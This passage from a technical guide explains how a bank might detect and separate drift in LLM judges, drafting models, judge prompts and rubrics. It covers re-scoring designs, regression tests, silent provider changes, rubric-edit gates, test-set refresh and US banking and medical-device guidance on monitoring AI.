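A random sample avoids the problem. If the bank needs extra failures in the sample, it can weight the results back to the original mix, but *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022) warns that weighting corrects the average without making the usual significance tests valid. To address this, Donoghue and Sgammato group answers by the score they first received and, within each group, compare the new scores with a second set of scores from the original period. In simulations, this kept the average false-alarm rate at or below about 2%, whatever the mix. The bank would therefore need to score some replies twice in March, before anyone suspects drift.

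### Old and new outputs, old and new judges

NAEP re-scores the same old answers, so only the scoring can change. At the bank, the system that writes the replies may have changed too. Li's continuous monitoring of anchors can detect a change in the judge, but the bank also wants to know how much that change contributed to its reported score.

Suppose the bank grades replies for clarity from 0 to 100. The average was 82 in March. By November, a new model drafts the replies, another new model judges them, and the average is 80. The mix of messages is the same. Staff score the replies from both months with both the old and new judges.

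| | Old judge | New judge | Effect of new judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| March replies (old system) | 82 | 78 | −4 |
| November replies (new system) | 84 | 80 | −4 |
| Effect of new system | +2 | +2 | |

The reported score fell from 82 to 80 because the dashboard compared March replies scored by the old judge with November replies scored by the new one. Both judges score the new system's November replies two points higher than the March replies, but the new judge scores both sets four points lower than the old judge does. The net change is therefore +2 − 4 = −2. A committee that saw only the dashboard might have withdrawn the new system even though it was better.

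The figure of 84 is the hardest to obtain, because the old judge has to score the new replies, and providers withdraw old models. Without it, the bank would still know that the judge's effect was −4 on the March replies and that the system's effect was +2 under the new judge. These are the right answers if the judge's effect is the same for both sets of replies, but the bank can't test that assumption with only the other three figures.

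The bank also should not copy the 82 from its March dashboard, because a judge with the same name may have changed since then. *QuantiBias* (2026), a study of bias in compressed language models, reports that a Gemini judge changed its labels between rounds of scoring without any change by the researchers. They found this by re-scoring 150 answers a day after the first scoring. Their Claude judge still matched 95.3% of its earlier decisions on whether an answer endorsed a statement. For comparisons between scores from before and after the Gemini change, the team re-scored samples of 150 answers in a single day and weighted the results to represent the full sets. The bank should likewise fill in all four cells at about the same time.

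The judge effect is also more precise than the system effect, because it comes from paired scores for the same letters. If the change in score varies between letters with a standard deviation of 8 points, the judge effect of −4 has a margin of error of about 0.8 with 400 letters. The system effect comes from comparing different letters from different months. If letters' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, its margin of error is about 2.1, so the two-point improvement could be due to chance.

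The system effect also includes any change in the mail. If there were more of the short app messages that the system handles badly in November, the new system might be better by more than two points. Weighting the replies by channel would remove some of the difference caused by the mail, and having both versions answer the same messages would remove all of it.

### When the effects do not add up

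Suppose the new judge had given the November replies 74 instead of 80. The new system would then score two points higher than the old one under the old judge and four points lower under the new judge. Switching to the new judge would change the score by −4 points on old replies and −10 on new ones. Statisticians call the difference between these two effects, here −6 points, an interaction.

Averaging gives −1 for the system and −7 for the judge, which add up to the reported fall of eight points, but neither judge's scores show the system getting one point worse. The bank should report all four scores and find the letters that caused the gap. Perhaps the new system explains refunds at greater length, which the old judge scored highly and the new one penalises as unclear. Complaint handlers would then have to use the standard to decide which judge is right about those letters, because more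 scores from the same judges wouldn't settle it.

*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) reports a much larger interaction in peer review. Two versions of Claude Opus reviewed papers submitted to ICLR 2027 and rated each from 1 to 4. On 183 randomly drawn papers, the older Opus 4.6 gave 62% a rating of 3 or 4, and the newer Opus 5.5 gave 10%. To find out why, Guo removed the ratings from the written critiques and had each version, acting as judge, rate both versions' critiques. The critiques correspond to the bank's replies. This table shows the share of 22 papers rated 3 or 4 when the judge could also see the paper.

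| | Judged by Opus 4.6 | Judged by Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Critiques by Opus 4.6 | 64% | about 36% |
| Critiques by Opus 5.5 | 14% | 14% |

Changing the critiques lowered the share that passed by 50 points under the old judge and by 23 under the new one, an interaction of 27 points (95% interval 9 to 45). The new judge passed far fewer of the old critiques than the old judge did, but no fewer of the new ones, possibly because so few of those passed anyway. The average effects of −36 points for the critiques and −14 for the judge don't show most of this.

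The judges' scores also depended on the evidence they were given. Opus 5.5 was 14 points harsher than Opus 4.6 when the judges had the papers, but 17 points more lenient on the same critiques without them. Re-scoring with part of the original evidence missing can therefore get even the direction of a judge's effect wrong.

A third judge can test whether each model simply treats its own writing differently. GPT-6.1 Sol read critiques of 79 papers, but not the papers themselves, and gave a 3 or 4 to 35–38% of the critiques by Opus 4.6 and 1% of those by Opus 5.5. The critiques therefore did affect the scores, though the harsher ones weren't necessarily more accurate.

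The calculation isn't worth doing if the judge gives nearly every output the same score, because the system effect will come out at about zero however much the system has changed. Zhang and Yang propose a check, using about 200 judge calls, before a new judge scores anything important. They first test whether the judge still separates good outputs from bad ones, then whether it has reordered items by more than its ordinary noise, and only then whether its average score has moved. They also tested whether new judges score differently because they know more. Giving the old and new versions of a judge the same background facts barely narrowed the gap between their scores, so supplying more context is unlikely to restore the old scores.

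### The same outputs under three judge prompts

A judge's instructions can matter as much as its model. In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, a workshop paper at ICLR 2026, Zhu had models from three providers score a fixed set of model outputs out of 10. Each judge scored only the other two providers' outputs, which gave six combinations of eight outputs each. Each output was supposed to have three sections, and Zhu counted a "hard-break" when the judge found that an output did not.

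The first experiment changed the prompt given to the models that wrote the outputs. When the prompt stated the format, 8 of 48 outputs were hard-breaks and the average score was 7.69. When the prompt only implied the format, 34 of 48 outputs were hard-breaks and the average score was 2.75.

Zhu then re-scored one combination, eight Gemini outputs with ChatGPT as the judge, under three versions of the judge's prompt.

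| Judge prompt | Hard-breaks | Average score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| v0 | 8 of 8 | 0 |
| v1 | 0 of 8 | 8 |
| v2 | 0 of 8 | 10 |

The same eight outputs went from complete failure to full marks, which also casts some doubt on the first experiment. If v0 was the baseline prompt in that experiment, these outputs accounted for 8 of its 34 hard-breaks, and v1 would have cut the total to 26 even if no other verdict had changed.

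Such a swing can happen, but eight outputs from one combination are too few to tell how often. These outputs also have no human labels, so the scores don't establish which prompt was right. Smaller effects seem to be common. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), leaving the list of valid scores out of a judge's prompt changed roughly 30% of scores by one point. Zhu's advice not to average scores from different judge prompts together is sound, and re-scoring the older outputs with the new prompt provides a comparable series.

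### Scoring under the old and new rules

The same method works for a new rubric or standard. When the September rule on refund calculations took effect, 95% of replies met the old rule and 70% met the new one. If the bank uses the same judge to score each month's sample under both rubrics for a while, its committee can see that the replies did not suddenly get worse.

Plotting the two series as separate lines, each labelled with its rule, is safer than joining them by adding 25 points to every score under the new rule, because the gap between the scores depends on how the system writes. Suppose staff correct the drafting prompt in October, and every reply that offers a refund now shows the calculation. In November, 95% of replies pass under both rules, and the joined series would show 120%. The bank should keep scoring under both rules at least until it has closed the last complaint that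 the old rule governs.

NAEP did something similar when it updated its long-running reading and mathematics tests, including its policy on accommodations for pupils with disabilities. According to the National Assessment Governing Board, it preserved the trend by collecting data under both the old and new procedures in 2003–04. The two sets of results differed. Without overlapping data, it is better to start a new trend. NCES treated the writing test's move to computers in 2011 as a break with earlier results.

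The bank can use a March letter's score under the September rubric only to see how much the system will have to change. When staff replace a faulty rubric and the rule stays the same, scores from the old rubric help explain the step in the chart, but the corrected rubric is the better measure for both periods, provided experts' verdicts support it.

### Records that make re-scoring possible

To find the cause of a shift by re-scoring, an operator needs the items themselves as well as a history of scores. *MOSS* (2026), a framework for monitoring search and recommendation systems, adds a record to a history file after every run, with the time, the judge's identity, the average and median scores, the share of items that triggered an alert and the number of items. An operator can use this history to notice a shift and see whether the judge's name changed at the same time, but cannot re-score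 the items from it.

To answer a supervisor's questions about old replies, the bank already needs the messages, replies, action logs, account facts and version names. Re-scoring also requires:

- any other documents that the system and judge could see, as they stood that day
- the full prompts and settings for the system and the judge
- the text of the rubric and the method for combining the checks
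- the judge's complete answer, as well as the score that software extracted from it.

Storing copies of documents is safer than storing links, because a judge that checks a March letter against November's account balance will find errors that weren't there. Storing complete answers also helps, because a shift may come from the software that reads them. Sunkavalli kept 110,571 requests and responses word for word in a store that nobody could overwrite, including the original value whenever a judge gave a score that the scale didn't allow. Zhu keeps prompts, outputs, judges' scores and summary tables in successive layers, so later steps never alter earlier ones.

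The sample must be random, and staff should draw it when the replies go out. An archive of complaints and failures would have the same bias as the balanced sample described earlier. Saving 400 replies a week gives 20,800 a year, which a judge could re-score for about $33 at $0.0016 a score.

Privacy is the harder constraint. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its British counterpart allow an organisation to keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as it needs the data for its purposes. The bank therefore needs a lawful basis for keeping the letters, a stated purpose that covers re-scoring, and a date for deleting them. It should also check that it may send them to the provider of a new judge. Replacing names and account numbers with codes reduces the risk to customers, but the letters usually remain personal data if the bank can still link them to people.

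Redaction can also affect scores, because a judge may penalise a letter addressed to a code instead of a name. Both judges should read the redacted copy so the bank doesn't compare scores for two different texts. If the bank deletes some letters early at customers' request, it should record how many, because the remaining sample may no longer represent the original mail.

### What stored outputs cannot reveal

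Re-scoring cannot detect a change in the world that the stored records don't contain. For example, the message about two fees came to mean something different after the bank changed its statements. If neither the messages nor the account facts show the new layout, both judges may approve an apology in both months. All four scores would then be the same, even though the November replies answer the wrong question. To find the problem, the bank would have to ask customers or count how many write again.

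Stored outputs also can't show what would have happened after a different reply. If a new judge fails a letter from March, the bank doesn't know whether a clearer letter would have kept that customer from going to the ombudsman.

A newer judge may have been trained on information that appeared after the outputs were written. Given only the titles of 60 papers that had already been accepted, rejected or withdrawn at ICLR, Opus 5.5 recognised 28 and was right all 27 times it named a first author. Opus 4.6 accepted all 11 decided papers that it claimed to recognise, when Guo expected it to accept about five. Private letters about overdraft fees are unlikely to be in a model's training data, but the ombudsman's published decisions may be. A judge trained on a decision published in June could mark down a letter written in March for not following it.

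## Regression tests and change control for models, prompts and rubrics

An organisation runs a regression test before it releases a change, comparing the old and new versions on the same fixed items. Re-scoring, by contrast, explains a change in the numbers after it has happened. In ordinary software, a function that adds 20% tax to £100 should return £120 every time, so one run is enough to check it. A language model may write a different letter to the same customer each time, and several of those letters may be acceptable. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, conclude that testers can reduce the risk of failure but cannot prove that such a system is correct.

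Testers used to limit the variation by setting a model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero. That option is disappearing. Anthropic removed the setting from the 21 October 2026 version of its programming interface (API), and requests that include it now fail.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen set of test cases that covers core tasks and past failures. Testers would run the set whenever the model, the prompt templates or the document retrieval method changes, and after major updates to the documents themselves. They would look for broken constraints, such as a new factual error or a weaker refusal, and would not require identical text.

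### Twelve new failures in 1,000 items

Suppose the bank wants to replace the model that drafts its replies. It runs the current model and the replacement on the same 1,000 messages with the same account facts, and scores both sets of replies with the same judge and rubric.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 938 | 12 |
| Old version fails | 7 | 43 |

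The pass rate falls from 95.0% to 94.5%. The exact McNemar test uses only the 19 items whose results changed, 12 from pass to fail and 7 from fail to pass, because the other 981 don't help to show which version is better. If the versions were equally good, a change in either direction would be equally likely, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 7 would be 0.36. The split would have to be at least 15 to 4 for that chance to fall below 5%.

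A p-value of 0.36 doesn't show that the new version is as good as the old one. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 1.4 points to a rise of 0.4, so if the bank can tolerate a fall of one point, it hasn't ruled out a larger one. If the same share of items changed, it would need about 6,000 messages to have an 80% chance of detecting a real half-point fall. Without pairing, it would need about 31,000 for each version.

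Someone should read the 12 new failures whatever the p-value is. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls these negative flips, meaning answers that were right under the old model and are wrong under the new one. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) treats a newly failing test as a reason to inspect, not as proof of a fault. If seven of the 12 concern joint accounts, and the test set has only 30 messages about joint accounts, the new version almost certainly has a problem with them. *CASPER* (2026) tracks regressions in slices like this because single items are too fine a unit and the overall average is too coarse. A slice is a group of related items on which a model should do uniformly well or badly.

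A regression test compares a system before and after a change, and the comparison is fair only if nothing else changes. In *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, a revision to the test harness changed which tests a model passed, even though the model's weights were fixed. A bank that swaps its model and rewrites its prompt in the same week should test each change separately.

### Repeated runs

Some of the 12 failures may be chance. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 messages are borderline, and each version handles any one of them correctly 90% of the time. Running each version once would then produce about nine new failures and nine new passes, even if the versions were equally good.

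Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured how much a single run misses. They asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 public test questions, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably changed if its pass rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant after a correction for testing many questions. When they shuffled the version labels, they found no changes using the same procedure.

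| Upgrade | Subject | Change in average (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

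In Xu and Wu's tests, every upgrade made answers to some questions reliably worse, even when it raised the average score. They chose tests that were neither trivial nor impossible for the models, so results on a bank's own messages might change less.

Across these upgrades and the direct one from 5.4 to 5.6 Sol, they found 202 reliable regressions. They then compared one randomly chosen run per version. In that comparison, 87 of the 202 appeared as new failures, 105 showed no change, and 10 appeared as improvements. There were also 88 new failures on questions that had not reliably got worse. Comparing single runs therefore missed more than half of the reliable regressions, and about half of the new failures it found were not reliable regressions.

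The bank can filter out chance failures by rerunning only its 12 flipped messages and ignoring the first result, but it would have to rerun every message to find regressions that the first run missed. Even if a message goes from always passing to always failing, it takes four runs per version for the change to reach significance at the 5% level. Running 1,000 messages 50 times on each of two versions would produce 100,000 replies, which a judge could score for about $160 at $0.0016 each. Drafting the replies would cost extra, and the staff time to read the failures would probably cost more than either drafting or scoring.

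The drop in the instruction-following score also depended on how strictly the scoring treated format. Between GPT-5.5 and 5.6 Sol, the score fell by 3.9 points under strict scoring, but by only 0.04 points when differences in format were allowed. The upgrade does almost no harm when a person reads the output, but if the bank's software extracts the refund amount from a fixed place in the reply, a format error can stop the payment.

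### Failures that block a release

If a bank averages its test results, a clumsy sentence and a leaked account number each count as one failure. The bank can avoid this by sorting types of failure by severity before it runs the test.

| Severity | Example | Rule for release |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The reply contains another customer's account details | One confirmed failure in any run blocks the release |
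| Serious | The reply states the wrong refund | The test must rule out a rise of more than an agreed amount |
| Minor | The reply repeats itself | Staff watch the average |

A person has to confirm the critical failures, because judges make mistakes. If a judge wrongly fails 1% of good replies, a test of 200 good replies has an 87% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Tests can also miss real failures. If a message triggers a leak in 2% of runs, there is a 36% chance that 50 runs will produce no leak.

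If the true failure rate were 1%, a random sample of 300 messages would still show no failures about 5% of the time. At 20,000 replies a week, that rate would mean 200 failures. When a test finds no failures, the usual shortcut for estimating the upper limit on the failure rate is to divide three by the number of messages, so 3,000 messages without a failure would lower the limit to about 0.1%, or 20 failures a week. Running 30 messages ten times each doesn't count as 300, because it covers only 30 customers' situations. The calculation also doesn't apply to difficult cases that staff picked by hand, because they aren't a random sample of the bank's mail.

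*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual trial of tests grouped by risk. Across several Claude models, functions for database queries and logins stayed stable, while tasks that required structured data changed more. One model wrote JavaScript for a task that called for Python. An overall correctness score could have hidden both the pattern and the error.

### ChatGPT in 2023

The best-known evidence that a provider's updates can break things also shows why the choice of test items matters. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The first test used 500 numbers, all of them prime. The share that GPT-4 correctly called prime fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, which Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* described as a complete reversal.

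The critique *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* added 500 composite numbers with no prime factor below 30. The March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". On that evidence, neither version could tell primes from composites, and only the default guess had changed.

Chen and colleagues' revised paper uses 500 primes and 500 composite numbers drawn at random. GPT-4's accuracy falls from 84.0% to 51.1%, about the level of guessing. The March version recognises about 70% of the composites, more than in the critique, because many random composites have an obvious factor such as 2 or 5. Depending on which of the three sets of numbers is used, accuracy seems to have collapsed, declined or been equally poor in both versions.

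The code results depended on the scoring. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks. When Chen and colleagues scored the code without the marks, the share that passed the tests rose from 52% to 70% over the same period. According to the critique, these results are not evidence that the model's capability declined, but a change in its behaviour can still break a product built on it, as the formatting marks would have done.

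### Changes without notice

The 2023 study compared two versions with separate names, but providers can also change a model without renaming it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists several such changes, including further training, a new system prompt (the provider's standing instructions) and quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely. In 2025, the Grok chatbot on the social network X ran with a modified system prompt on three occasions. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third.

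In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for changes to deployed models from outside the provider. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints, each a single model served by a single provider. They requested one token (a word or part of a word) and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed, partly because providers process many customers' requests together, so the team compared each set of 24 readings with the adjacent set of 24 and flagged only unusually large differences.

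The team found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, at seven of the ten providers. None were at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. All but three of the suspected changes involved open-weight models, which a customer might expect to stay the same because anyone can download the weights. When the team asked about some earlier suspected changes, two providers declined to give details and two did not reply. Nebius AI, one of the two that declined, said it makes changes regularly.

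No provider confirmed a particular change, and the method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. It also needs the probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, supplied. But hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, so they are a cheap way to decide when to run the full regression test. Without the probabilities, the bank can run part of its test set every day, though it should expect some inconsistent results. *Test Before You Deploy* reports that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. The paper interprets this as a sign of a silent change, but one failure could equally be ordinary variation.

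Announced retirements come with a date, but the notice can be short. Anthropic gave notice on 30 September 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. Amazon Bedrock, which also sells access to Claude models, sets its own retirement dates, so a bank that uses Bedrock can't rely on Anthropic's. On its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI promises only three months' notice for specialised variants of its general models, such as those tuned for chat. A bank whose approval committee meets every quarter could lose a model between meetings, so it would do better to test a replacement before any notice arrives.

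### Four gates for rubric edits

A new rubric needs a regression test too, since self-review by a language model can move a rubric far from its standard. Asgari and colleagues tested four gates, or rules for accepting edits, on ten series of such revisions to their cloud-security rubrics. The regression gate used labelled reports from four of the 12 environments. The credit gate checked each environment's rubric against labelled reports from that environment. The team evaluated all four gates on the eight environments that the regression gate had not used.

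| Gate | What it blocks | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | The whole revision, if it costs two or more correct verdicts on either good or flawed reports, or misses an unforeseen omission that the rubric used to catch | It accepted damage that did not show in its own labelled reports |
| Provenance freeze | Any change to checks that came from people or labels, and any new check that fails more than half of all reports | It let in new checks that failed a minority of good reports |
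| Per-check credit | Deleting a check that alone catches a flaw, or adding one that fails a correct report | It allowed the deletion of checks for rare flaws |
| Credit and freeze combined | Everything that either of those two gates blocks | It let in one rewritten check that failed good reports |

The regression gate rejected every revision in nine of the ten series. In the tenth, it accepted an edit that changed no verdict in the gate's four environments. In the other eight environments, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 95.8% to 70.8%.

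The freeze worked well for the checks it covered, but in one series new checks cut the pass rate for correct reports to 83.3%. The credit gate kept that rate between 83.3% and 100% in the series that began with handwritten rubrics. The gate did not protect the open-ended question about other weaknesses, because the only evidence that the question was useful had been removed. Each environment had just one report with an unforeseen omission, and the team hid that report's label so it would not influence the report's own evaluation. The share of these omissions caught fell from 100% to between 25% and 50%.

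The combined gate kept nine of the ten series within five points of their starting quality. In the tenth, Sonnet rewrote the open question so heavily that the software treated it as a new check, and the pass rate for correct reports fell from 75.0% to 58.3%. The team recommends keeping at least two labelled examples of each rare flaw per environment.

On the public datasets, the combined gate held the pass rate for faithful RAGTruth responses at 71.4%, but the rate for consistent SummEdits summaries fell from 78.4% to 68.6%. Without a gate, it fell to 58.8%. The regression gate accepted that full fall because its own test items showed a loss of only one summary. The team had already used those items to improve the rubric.

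All four gates are reliable only if the standard has stayed the same. After the September change to the rule on refunds, the regression and credit gates would reject a correctly rewritten check if the test letters still had their March labels. The freeze would also block it, because a person wrote the original check. Before using any gate, the bank therefore has to relabel these letters, as it does its anchors, and unfreeze the checks that depend on the amended clause.

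### Locking a rubric

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* describes RULERS, a scoring system from January 2026 that takes freezing further. A language model turns a human rubric into a detailed bundle of checks, score descriptions and rules for evidence. Software stores the bundle with a hash, a short code computed from the text, so that even a one-character edit changes the code. The judge then applies the same bundle to every item, marks each check as absent, partly present or clearly present, and cites evidence that software can verify. Finally, a statistical model fitted to 200 human-scored examples converts the results to the human scale.

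The tests used four datasets (two of essays, one of summaries and one of short texts written from data) and four judge models from the GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 families. RULERS agreed with human scores more closely than four other methods did in 14 of the 16 combinations of dataset and model. On one set of essays, its agreement was 0.68 to 0.72, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and no other method exceeded 0.56. RULERS ends by converting its scores to the human scale, a step the other methods did not get. Adding it to the simplest of them raised that method's agreement on those essays from 0.46 to 0.54 with GPT-4o-mini as judge, still well below the 0.71 for RULERS.

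Locking accounts for only part of the gain. Without it, agreement fell on all four datasets, by 0.02 to 0.07, though the fall on any one dataset could be due to chance.

Locking a rubric stops a judge, or an employee under pressure to raise the pass rate, from reinterpreting it, but it also preserves the rubric's flaws. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* acknowledges this for rubrics that were vague or incomplete from the start, and the same is true of a rubric that is out of date because the law has changed. The bank could use the hash to prove to a supervisor in November that it had used its March rubric throughout, but if the rule changed in September, the bank would have been applying an outdated rubric since then.

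The bank can resolve most of this conflict by locking each version of the rubric instead of locking the rubric permanently. Each version would have a start date and a link from every check to its clause. An amendment, an ombudsman's decision or a set of expert verdicts would be a valid reason to open a new version, but a low pass rate would not. Staff should edit only the affected checks. Regenerating the whole bundle with a model doesn't produce the same result each time, so it might also change checks for clauses that nobody had amended.

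### How test sets age

A test set becomes less useful each time engineers tune a system to it. Suppose they test 20 prompts on 400 items, each prompt with a true pass rate of 95%, and keep the one that scores best. If the scores vary independently, the winner will score about 97%, and the two extra points will disappear in live use. The SummEdits result shows the same risk for rubrics.

Test items can also leak into a model's training data, so the model may have memorized the answers it gets right. To reduce this risk, Chen and colleagues in 2023 used the 50 newest easy problems from LeetCode, a site for programming exercises. Those problems are now old enough to be in any model's training data.

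Some test sets become too easy. Before their main study, Xu and Wu tried 30 questions from each of several tests and counted those that at least one model answered correctly between 10% and 90% of the time. Only two questions from MMLU-Pro, a widely used test of knowledge, met this criterion, compared with 21 from a hard mathematics test. Questions that every model always gets right can't show which version is better. The bank should still keep some easy items for critical failures, since a new version might break something that has always worked.

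Finally, live traffic changes over time. Reweighting the March items can match November's mix of channels, but it can't add messages about a product the bank launched in June.

### Refreshing a test set

The bank could replace 300 of its 1,000 items each year with a random sample of recent messages, newly labelled under the current rule. Before it retires the old set, it should run the current system on both. Suppose the current system scores 95% on the old set and 91% on the new one, and a proposed replacement scores 93% on the new one. The replacement is two points better on the same items, although a chart showing only 95% followed by 93% would suggest a decline. The 700 items in both sets also allow a paired comparison with earlier versions, if the bank kept those versions' results for each item.

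Failures that staff find in live use belong in the regression test, but not in the average score. Adding 50 known failures to a set of 1,000 cases on which the system scores 95% would lower the score to 90.5%, although the system hadn't changed. The bank can report the results on these failures separately.

The bank can also seal part of the test set, so that engineers never see the items and only the people who approve releases can run them. If a system scores 97% on 700 open items and 94% on 300 sealed ones, the gap is about the largest that chance would normally produce. A wider gap would suggest that engineers had tuned the system to the open items. Engineers still learn a little each time the sealed items are run, because they find out whether their latest version passed, so the bank should limit these runs and eventually replace the sealed items too.

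A team can remove an item from the regression set when the item's rule no longer governs any open complaint, or when customers have stopped sending messages like it. The team should not remove an item because the new version fails it.

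## What regulators require, and which kinds of drift their rules reach

The main US and EU texts on monitoring deployed AI mostly cover inputs and outcomes. They cover changes in the law much less, and none of them requires a check on the judge. A bank could maintain a fresh test set, an anchor set and a dated rubric for years without any regulator asking for them. Most of the texts are not binding. The exception, Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act, will have little practical effect before December 2027.

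### SR 26-2 and statistical models in US banks

From 2011 to 2026, US banks managed their statistical models under a supervisory letter, SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it with the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

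The guidance covers complex methods that turn data into quantitative estimates, such as a model that predicts loan defaults. Four passages bear on drift.

The first is on outcomes analysis, which "compares model outputs to corresponding real-world outcomes". Suppose a lender's model predicts that 4% of 2,000 borrowers, or 80 people, will default within a year, and 104 do. If borrowers default independently of one another, the excess is about 2.7 standard deviations, which would rarely happen by chance. The agencies suggest that a bank consider adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding a model when errors persist beyond thresholds that the bank itself sets. Outcomes analysis can reveal concept drift because it uses real labels, but in this example the labels take a year to arrive and cover only the applicants who got a loan.

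Ongoing monitoring checks whether a model still works properly when the bank's products, exposures, activities or clients change, when its data become less relevant, or when the market shifts. New clients can cause data drift and new market conditions can cause concept drift, but the list does not include changes in the law.

"Effective challenge" means critical analysis by objective experts at every stage of a model's life. These experts need relevant knowledge, independence, and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. This requirement is the most likely to expose a faulty rubric, because such an expert could ask why letters that give no reasons pass. A language model that reviews its own rubric lacks both the independence and the standing.

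The last passage, on vendors, says that a bank should check that a vendor's models are accurate, suited to their purpose and "continue to be reliable", even if it never sees the vendor's code or data. The word "continue" implies repeated checks, but the agencies do not suggest that banks ask for notice of updates or test a new version before it goes live.

The agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", though they can still act against violations of law and unsafe or unsound practices. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and to matter to smaller banks only if their models are unusually numerous or complex, or are used for work far from ordinary community banking.

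A footnote also excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". If the invented bank were American, the guidance would cover its loan model but not the system that drafts its letters or the judge that scores them, since those two are language models. The agencies leave the bank to decide, through its own risk management, what controls are appropriate for such tools.

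### Checklists that still cite SR 11-7

An internal audit checklist is a kind of rubric, and it can drift from the standard it was based on. Suppose a bank's auditors use a checklist written from SR 11-7, which called for a review of each model at least once a year. One check therefore fails any model that has gone more than 12 months without a review. SR 11-7 has since been withdrawn, and SR 26-2 sets no such interval. Under SR 26-2, the timing can depend on the model's purpose, how often it changes and what data are available. An auditor who still uses the old check will fail a model at 13 months for missing a deadline that no longer applies.

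The bank may have good reasons to keep annual reviews. If it keeps them, it should record the annual schedule as its own policy, so that nobody mistakes a breach of that policy for a departure from current supervisory guidance.

Searching the bank's documents for "SR 11-7" won't find every outdated reference. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agency withdrew three of its own documents on the same day: its version of the 2011 guidance, which had a different number, its handbook booklet on model risk, and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. A checklist could cite any of these. The table that links each check to a clause and version would show which checks to review.

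### What US supervisors ask about generative AI

In April, the OCC said the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. By early December there was no clear sign that they had issued it.

PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reports that by June examiners had already begun asking about AI during routine examinations. In September, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026), the umbrella group for state supervisors, whose members oversee about 79% of US banks, published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

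The OCC (2026) followed on 4 November with a framework for its own examiners. The framework refers to AI as "super intelligence", a term from a recent executive order that covers what US law previously called artificial intelligence. It has 16 components, including performance monitoring, testing and vendor risk, and the OCC expects to update it regularly.

Some of these components come closer to addressing silent drift than SR 26-2 does. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may reassess each use when material changes occur and adapt its checks to its reliance on "third-party or continuously updated models", a description that fits a judge rented from a provider. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. A bank that monitored both would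 be less likely to miss failures among customers in arrears when average performance is good.

The OCC's framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Banks can still read it to learn what examiners are likely to ask. Their other legal duties remain, and Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that a lack of guidance doesn't relieve banks of the obligation to address the risks. If a drafting system sends misleading letters, the bank is responsible for them whether or not a supervisor has written about language models.

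### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first considered a new approval route for algorithms that adapt over time. It has since moved towards detailed recommendations that cover a device's whole life, including continuous monitoring, according to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*. Draft guidance from January 2025 takes this approach. FDA guidance, whether draft or final, does not bind manufacturers.

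The FDA has also issued guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI devices, as Knobbe Martens' *How to Measure Performance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* notes. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

A plan of this kind can speed up the response to drift that somebody foresaw. If the artery-mapping algorithm at the Mayo Clinic had been a commercial device, its maker might have planned to retrain it on images from new types of scanner. But the plan would not have revealed that the algorithm was failing on those images. Such plans are also less useful when a medical society redefines a disease, because nobody can specify how to test against a definition that doesn't exist yet.

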